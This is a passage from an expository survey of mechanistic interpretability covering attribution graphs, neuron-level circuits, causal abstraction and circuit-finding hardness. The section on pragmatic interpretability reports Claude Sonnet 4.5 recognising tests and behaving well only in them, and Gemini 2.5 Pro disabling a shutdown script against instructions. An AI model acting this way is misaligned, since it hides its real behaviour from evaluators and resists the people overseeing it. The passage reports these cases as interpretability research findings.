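These causes don't all make separate parts equally hard to find. The divisor is a single number that summarises the whole stream, like the average temperature of a room in Simon's building, and a researcher can measure and correct for it. McGrath and colleagues also report that ablating one layer usually affects only a few later layers, which is closer to near-decomposability than to everything depending on everything else. The backup heads and cancelling neurons are harder to handle because researchers have to find them separately for each behaviour.

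### Dallas, Texas, Austin

More recent work traces circuits in much larger models and breaks the models into units smaller than attention heads. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training.

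Lindsey and colleagues considered most neurons polysemantic, so instead of tracing them, they built a replacement model, in which a more interpretable network stands in for the blocks of neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The network is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output at that layer and every later one. Like other transcoders, it uses few features at a time, an average of 235 per token in Haiku.

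The replacement is far from exact. For Haiku, the normalised error in the reproduced outputs was 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, the replacement chose the same next token half the time.

To explain a single prompt, they therefore add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the part of the original neurons' output that the features fail to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns (the proportions in which each head mixes information from different positions) and the divisors that rescale the stream at their values from the original run. With these additions, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is little evidence that the explanation is good, because the error terms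 supply whatever the features miss.

All remaining interactions between features are then linear, apart from each feature's own activation threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". It contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 4, and an eighth of it is unexplained. Error terms have no inputs of their own in this calculation, so tracing stops at each one.

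The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically eliminates nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and the smaller graph explains about four fifths as much of the model's behaviour. A graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people group related features by hand.

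In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a memorised shortcut.

### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

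The most convincing test changed the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what causal abstraction requires, since changing the variable "state" in a simple two-step algorithm would have the same result. The match is only rough, because the researchers altered whole groups of features at once, and usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

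Ameisen and colleagues also compared the replacement model with the original in finer detail. The two reacted fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Judged by how well the replacement matches the original, the features reproduce individual steps much better than long chains of steps.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their published accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal but useful, because most papers on circuits report only successes.

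Some of the failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

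Error terms cause other failures. One prompt asked Haiku to write malware, but with scrambled capitalization and some scrambled spelling. Haiku refused, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a good example of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that short explanations fail in the unusual cases where the risks lie. But the transcoder had probably seen little text like this prompt, so the error terms don't show that Haiku processed it in a disorderly way. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss computations that matter for safety.

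A third difficulty is that the features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Grouping features by hand solves this for a single graph, but different prompts activate different members of a group, so it is hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

### The same question in Llama's own neurons

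Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same question using the model's own neurons instead of a replacement for them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the model's top answers; 257 neurons scored above their threshold. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked out 23 with particularly clear meanings and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital, and saying "Austin".

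Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model, using a different kind of unit. This agreement is some evidence that the categories are not artifacts of the methods, but it is weaker because Arora and colleagues knew the categories in advance and chose the 23 neurons by hand. Some of the neurons also fit their categories loosely. One of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'".

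The interventions are stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a constant, and for five of the six groups this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Altering the sixth group, the state group, didn't change the top answer.

They also tested a single neuron from the capital-naming group on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, changing its activation was enough to turn the top answer from the capital into the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Shone and Dunlap had found that making the same model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The results are compatible because this neuron seems to affect which kind of answer the model gives rather than what it has stored about Texas.

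Using the model's own neurons avoids error terms, since the neurons reproduce the model exactly. But the readable explanation uses only 23 of the 257 neurons (9 percent), and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To compare neurons with other units, Arora and colleagues used a simpler task, subject-verb agreement, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and has to prefer "does" to "do". The score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Two ratios then measure how good a circuit C is:

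faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the full model's score. The researchers compute m(C) by setting every unit outside the circuit to its average activation, m(M without C) by doing this to the units inside the circuit, and m(∅) by doing it to all units. Suppose the full model scores 4.2, the circuit alone 3.8, the model without the circuit 0.6, and the model with all units set to their averages 0.2. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.1.

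A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.) Both measures are necessary because networks can be redundant. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either circuit alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the model works just as well without it. Completeness would therefore reveal the problem with a circuit that included the name movers but missed their backups. This test is still easier to pass than the one Wang and colleagues used, because it removes the whole circuit at once without testing the most damaging combinations.

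Arora and colleagues chose the neurons for their circuits by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each neuron they calculated

attribution = (activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × slope

The slope is how much the score m would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. The researchers calculated it in a simplified version of the model that keeps the attention patterns, among other things, fixed. The neurons with the highest attributions formed the circuit, which they then tested in the original model.

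A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits made of neurons therefore needed about as few units as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which contradicts the usual reason for abandoning neurons.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the output vector that each block adds to the residual stream instead of the neuron activations that are combined to produce it. With one standard attribution method, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output vector's entries. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons. The output vector has no such preferred axes. The size of a circuit therefore depends heavily on where in the block the researcher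 looks, even though both circuits describe the same computation.

### What the small circuits leave out

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they work together. Arora and colleagues also examined the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, which can have up to about 500,000 connections per sentence. They needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. If 1,000 parts were arranged in nested groups of ten, there would be only 4,995 pairs to check. The behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons, but nobody has shown that those neurons form a nearly decomposable system.

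The agreement task is also narrow. It uses four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Wang and colleagues also used templates to find the indirect-object circuit, and adding one more sentence made its heads do something the team hadn't studied. Arora and colleagues showed that the method still works without the second sentence of each pair, but they tested this on the same templates.

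A larger gap is that the circuit leaves out attention. In the athlete sentence, the model has to take the verb's number from "athlete" and ignore "managers", which is closer to the verb. Attention heads carry information between words, so they must do at least part of this selection. Arora and colleagues ablate only neurons in their tests and leave the heads working normally, so their 200 neurons are sufficient only in combination with all the model's attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the opposite gap by explaining heads but not neurons.

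### Judging explanations by their uses

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, because near-complete explanations still seem far out of reach and partial ones are already useful. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable task that stands in for it. It then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model at all. The team argues that more researchers should move toward this approach, but does not claim that more ambitious work is useless.

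Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its usual tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025) stresses in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

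The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reproduced activations. It now thinks it learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

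In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its assigned maths problems and comply, so the researchers didn't need to analyse its internals. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

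These cases show that incomplete understanding can be useful, and the Sonnet result is a clear success if the goal is to find and steer a behaviour. But the 8 percent figure is hard to interpret. The steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the real rate could be higher. The steering could also have disturbed something else and caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Someone who understood the mechanism could tell these possibilities apart. The steering was still enough to show the auditors that 0 percent was wrong, which was mainly what they needed to know.

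*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability research compete on these tasks with methods that avoid the overhead of looking inside the model. In its view, the research that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post makes the related point that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work.

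The objection is strongest for steering, where a method can succeed without explaining anything. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. A false explanation would fail such a test. Wang and colleagues' repeated-name sentences were a modest test of the same kind, because the circuit predicted a failure that then occurred. But such tasks favour questions that someone already knows how to score. The team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

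Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One commenter replies that even an approximate but robust account has looked hard to reach in practice, because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.

A third approach, suggested in *Scalable End to End Interpretability*, is to train specialised AI assistants to do the interpreting. The obvious way to check their answers is to test them on a model whose circuit people already know, but the indirect-object circuit is now too famous for this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 refers to heads "reported" in earlier work and credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University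 of California, Berkeley. An assistant that names the right heads may be remembering the literature, so a fair test requires a circuit that nobody has published.

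## Whether a network has only one correct description

When researchers test an AI assistant on a circuit they already know, they assume that circuit is the only right answer. Other circuits or algorithms might pass the same tests. Whether they do depends on what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and the usual formal definition is causal abstraction.

### Swapping one value for another

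Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

s = a + b

output = s + c

On the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) again but replace s with the 9 from the other run, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention.

A network that carries out this algorithm should have some part that plays the role of s. To test a candidate, a researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the candidate's activations from the second run into the first, and lets the network finish. If the candidate holds a + b, the network outputs 12. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on every swap.

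The candidate can be a group of neurons, but it can also be a direction or a more complicated combination of activations. In that case the researcher needs an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The swap then takes place in those coordinates:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with one coordinate taken from φ(h′))

Here h and h′ are the activations on the two inputs. Researchers usually choose the algorithm first, then use training to find a φ that gives a high score.

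### Several algorithms that pass

A very simple network can match several algorithms at once. Suppose its middle layer has three neurons that copy the inputs a, b and c, and its output neuron adds all three. This network never computes a + b separately, but it still matches an algorithm that adds a and b first and then adds c. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and a researcher replaces the first two neurons' activations with 4 and 5, the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The algorithm also outputs 12 when its value for a + b is replaced with 9. The outputs agree for any original and replacement inputs, so the algorithm scores 100 percent. Algorithms that add b and c first, or a and c first, also score 100 percent if the researcher replaces the activations of the corresponding two neurons. With ten inputs instead of three, the same design would match 1,012 algorithms that first add up some of the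 numbers and then add the rest.

In one sense all of these descriptions are true. Each treats a group of neurons as a single quantity and leaves out the differences within the group, much as a room's average temperature leaves out the differences between its cubicles. But someone who tested only the first algorithm might wrongly conclude from its perfect score that the network adds a and b before it deals with c. A network whose middle layer held only a + b and c would pass the first test and fail the other two, because nothing in that layer separates a from b. Testing rival algorithms can therefore distinguish the two networks, but only if someone thinks of those algorithms.

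Trained networks can also match more than one algorithm, according to a result by Méloux and colleagues cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). Where a network implements an algorithm can be ambiguous too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that there may be several alignment maps between a single network and a single algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

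Automatic searches for circuits have a similar problem in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which one standard method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. The model may have several circuits for the behaviour, or the method may be unreliable.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The problem becomes much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, in the sense of agreeing on all interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

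- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. The paper shows that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

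The theorem holds because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table with an entry for each set of activations. For each swap, the map can then supply activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network and the activations.

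A map can supply a step that is missing from the system, as a small circuit shows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair does (B₂), then compares the results. The paper's circuit instead computes the final answer directly from all four objects (D₂) and passes it to the output. It also computes whether the first pair matches (D₁), but the output doesn't depend on this.

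Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair alone. But B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so every state of the circuit translates into a state of the algorithm and back. The translation makes interventions awkward. To set B₁ to "match", a researcher has to fix D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. This rewiring would add the separate check of the second pair that the algorithm is supposed to describe.

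### Algorithms in untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the same task with pairs and compared three kinds of map. The first could only select neurons, the second could also rotate the activation space, and the third was a reversible neural network of up to ten layers.

With rotations, the natural algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network does the comparisons. With the most flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly and the difference disappeared. These maps even scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

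The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers tried to match an algorithm for the indirect-object task to Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The flexible maps matched it to models with random weights with 100 percent accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned to do the task.

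An untrained model can't be using an algorithm for finding the indirect object, so the algorithm must come from the map. The theorem doesn't cover such models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score from a flexible map is therefore almost no evidence about what a network does.

### Allowing only simple maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps, or just rotations, and there is some evidence that this helps. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an earlier experiment on the task with pairs in which researchers could match the natural algorithm to groups of neurons only after a rotation. In the largest of the Pythia models, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps therefore seem to reflect something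 the model learned.

Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. The restriction could also hide real structure, because small recurrent networks can store sequences in ways that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables this way.

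Linear maps can also make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. A competent English model continues both "the man" and "the woman" with singular verbs. An algorithm in which the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are" is plainly the wrong description. But suppose the model has a neuron g that is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and that no later part reads it. Another neuron, n, makes the verb plural when it is above zero, and it is −1 for both subjects. A linear map can rewrite the two neurons as

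u = g

v = n − g

For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. If a researcher replaces u with the 1 from "the woman" and leaves v alone, converting back gives n = v + u = 1, and the model outputs "are". The map causes this because v is n − g, so holding v fixed while raising g by 2 also raises n by 2.

The paper calls the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and separate the cases clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. They found the gender example in a real model, Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

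A more worrying example involves an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a published benchmark suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average.

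The paper acknowledges that self-repair could hide some of the damage, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the researchers could use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

They also found a way to recognise parasites. With a real feature, such as the subject's grammatical number, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions of activation space that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasite cases, the original sentences or sums all lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the swaps pushed them out of that region, perpendicular to the direction that separated them. This check is more informative than the score alone, but it doesn't make the description unique. The network that copies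 a, b and c matches three algorithms even if the map can only select neurons.

### Requiring the description to generalise

Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem, which they connect to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions make it trivial to say that a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, because even a very complicated map gives a researcher real control over the network. But they argue that few of these algorithms explain anything. People usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and an explanation should help with that.

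Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the natural algorithm, the same procedure should work for arrows that point up or down. Failure with arrows would show that the earlier description was too general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that, in language models, variables found with linear maps help predict performance on altered tasks, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers after researchers change the currency.

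This requirement does rule out some bad descriptions. The flexible maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested scored poorly on indirect-object sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. But the maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The parasite features also passed tests on held-out examples.

Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter's team found such maps strikingly hard to learn, even with flexible reversible networks. In the task with pairs, they were hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms, which kept a copy of the first object and scored about 50 percent with every kind of map. The other two reached nearly perfect scores, so the difficulty of learning a map is not a reliable safeguard.

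Generalisation doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, because the three algorithms for adding a, b and c match the copying network on every possible input. In a case like this, the choice of description may not matter for predicting the answer, but it matters more for predicting errors. Suppose no neuron can hold a value above 10, and the input is (6, 7, −5). A network that adds a and b first would get 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 8. Someone who believed the copying network works this way would expect it to give 5 too, but it gives 8.

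### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers could try to settle on one description by always preferring the smallest circuit. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how hard such circuits are to find. The problem is to decide whether a plain network of ReLU neurons with a yes-or-no output contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. The circuit has to match on a single input in one version of the problem and on every possible input in the other.

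They proved that both problems are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows as at most a fixed power of the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Trying every possibility quickly becomes infeasible as the network grows. Even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. In a graph of people and their friendships, a clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else. Adolfi and colleagues convert any such graph into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of

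k(k−1)/2 + k + 2

neurons if and only if the graph has a clique of k people. For three people, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. An efficient method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find cliques efficiently, which nobody knows how to do in general. The construction also shows that the smallest circuit need not be unique, since a graph with two separate groups of three friends gives a network with two different circuits of eight neurons.

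The difficulty remains even if we look only for small circuits or limit the size of the weights. Approximation doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and that some percentage margins are also too tight to guarantee efficiently. These results leave open a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

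These results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult graph problems, and there is no obvious reason training would produce similar ones. Engineers regularly solve large NP-hard problems in chip design because the cases they meet have useful structure. Under widely held assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that fail in only a small number of cases. But they count those cases among all possible networks, so an efficient method could still work on trained ones. They conclude that efficient methods will need extra knowledge about the structure of the problem or restrictions on the architecture.

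The hardness results show that being able to read every weight and alter every activation isn't enough to make the search for a circuit easy. They also mean that a claim to have found the smallest circuit, or the only one, needs support from something specific to the network. But they don't show that trained networks are impossible to reverse-engineer. Wang and colleagues found a useful circuit in GPT-2 small without searching every set of heads, and they didn't need the smallest one.

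### What source code settles

Designed software also has many correct descriptions. A program that contains the line s = a + b followed by s + c would pass an interchange test for s. But the order in which whole numbers are added does not change the result, so the compiler may rearrange the additions and have the processor add b and c first. The source code still records which description the programmer intended.

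The order in which a program adds numbers sometimes affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 is rounded to −10²⁰. Both orders would pass tests on small whole numbers. Anyone with the source code can see which order was intended and which inputs will cause errors.

Source code and its documentation also help distinguish an error from a design choice. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the natural algorithm for pairs except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, so by the strict definition it is the better description. Most people would prefer to say that the network uses the first algorithm and makes a mistake. With a program, they could support this by pointing to what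 its author meant it to do.

A network has no author whose intentions could decide which description is correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm might still be preferable because it is simpler and so more likely to predict new behaviour, or because the larger system tends to correct the odd answer as an error. Both are reasonable grounds, but they make the choice depend on what someone wants to predict.

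## Training methods that produce separable parts

The training method may affect whether a network divides into separable parts, even though nobody designs the division. Entanglement might be unavoidable for a given task, in which case researchers can only look for better ways to analyse the network. But if it results from how training searches for a solution, a different search method might find networks that are easier to take apart. One way to tell is to compare networks that do exactly the same thing but were found by different search methods.

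### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel gives the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Researchers can also draw any neuron's activations as a picture.

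One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then copied the networks that generated the chosen pictures, changing weights and sometimes adding neurons. Visitors had no fixed target and picked whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights. They trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts all the weights in small steps.

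The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their neurons are organised differently. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent things apart.

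Kumar and colleagues tested for the difference with weight sweeps. They changed one weight gradually, left the others alone and redrew the picture at each step. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the idea with the function y = |x|. One network could compute it as

y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

and another as

y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x)

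If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give the same outputs. Raising k to 1.2 makes both arms of the V steeper, so the function stays symmetric. Raising a to 1.2 makes only the right arm steeper, because the second network stores the slope twice, once for each arm.

In the Picbreeder network, sweeping one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and sweeping another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps produce meaningless distortions and almost always break the image's symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in their paper to show both networks at their best, but they also released the sweeps for every weight.

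The trained network might only look disorganised because its features don't line up with its neurons, as in the tanh network that Saha and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked along the directions in which the activations vary most, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, but the network still looked disorganised. These checks make it unlikely that the features are simply rotated relative to the neurons, though the trained linear maps that Saha and colleagues used would be a harder test.

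### How far the skull generalises

The task did not require the trained network to be disorganised, since a tidy network with the same layout produces the same skull image. But that image originally came from the tidy network, so a tidy solution was bound to exist. Nobody knows whether a tidy solution exists for predicting text.

The weight sweep also tests something close to what Picbreeder selected for. According to Lehman and Stanley, visitors' choices favoured networks whose altered copies varied in ways that people found interesting. Gradient descent only had to match the final picture. This makes the difference between the two networks less surprising, but it supports the view that the search method matters.

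Kumar and colleagues call their networks a toy domain, and they have much less evidence about language models. They asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different kinds of object. The errors would be explained equally well if GPT-3 used a single procedure and the animal words disrupted it, and three trials of a model from 2020 are weak evidence about current models. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear in larger models, but they think the underlying disorganisation could remain.

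Ordinary training sometimes produces separable parts too. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token was an arbitrary code for the combined output of all five, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking one process takes two dimensions. A network that tracks the processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

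The trained transformers used about ten dimensions, with each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, the transformers still learned the separate version first and only gradually added dimensions. This is good evidence that gradient descent can favour separation when the data consist of independent parts. However, the evidence is about how a transformer represents the state of each process, not whether separate machinery computes each one. It also doesn't test whether a network stores a repeated regularity once, which the trained skull network failed to do.

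Changing the training objective can also make gradient descent produce tidier networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to reproduce a Picbreeder butterfly had more regular neurons that better followed the butterfly's symmetry. In a transformer learning division modulo 97, the best version of the method reached grokking in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone, excluding the compute used to train the second network. Faster generalisation also isn't the same as having separable parts, since the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied was already fairly tidy without the penalty.

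To look for a practical benefit of unified networks, Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained each network on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again, and measured how much its outputs changed on the remaining inputs. The unified networks forgot substantially less than ordinary ones. But Lehman and Stanley chose variations that suited the unified networks, and too large a change could still damage their organisation. They also point out that a task can have several equally good unified solutions. For example, |x| between −1 and 1 could also be part of a repeating triangular wave.

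### Selecting for modules

Two earlier experiments in artificial evolution got modules by changing what the search rewarded, which in Thompson's experiment was only the circuit's output.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that changing goals can produce them. They evolved circuits of logic gates with four inputs, x, y, z and w, and switched every few generations between two goals:

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

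(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results. The search typically found working circuits with no clear parts when the goal was fixed, but alternating between the goals produced circuits with a separate part for each comparison. A few small changes could adapt these circuits to the other goal. Switching between goals that didn't share subgoals generally didn't have this effect.

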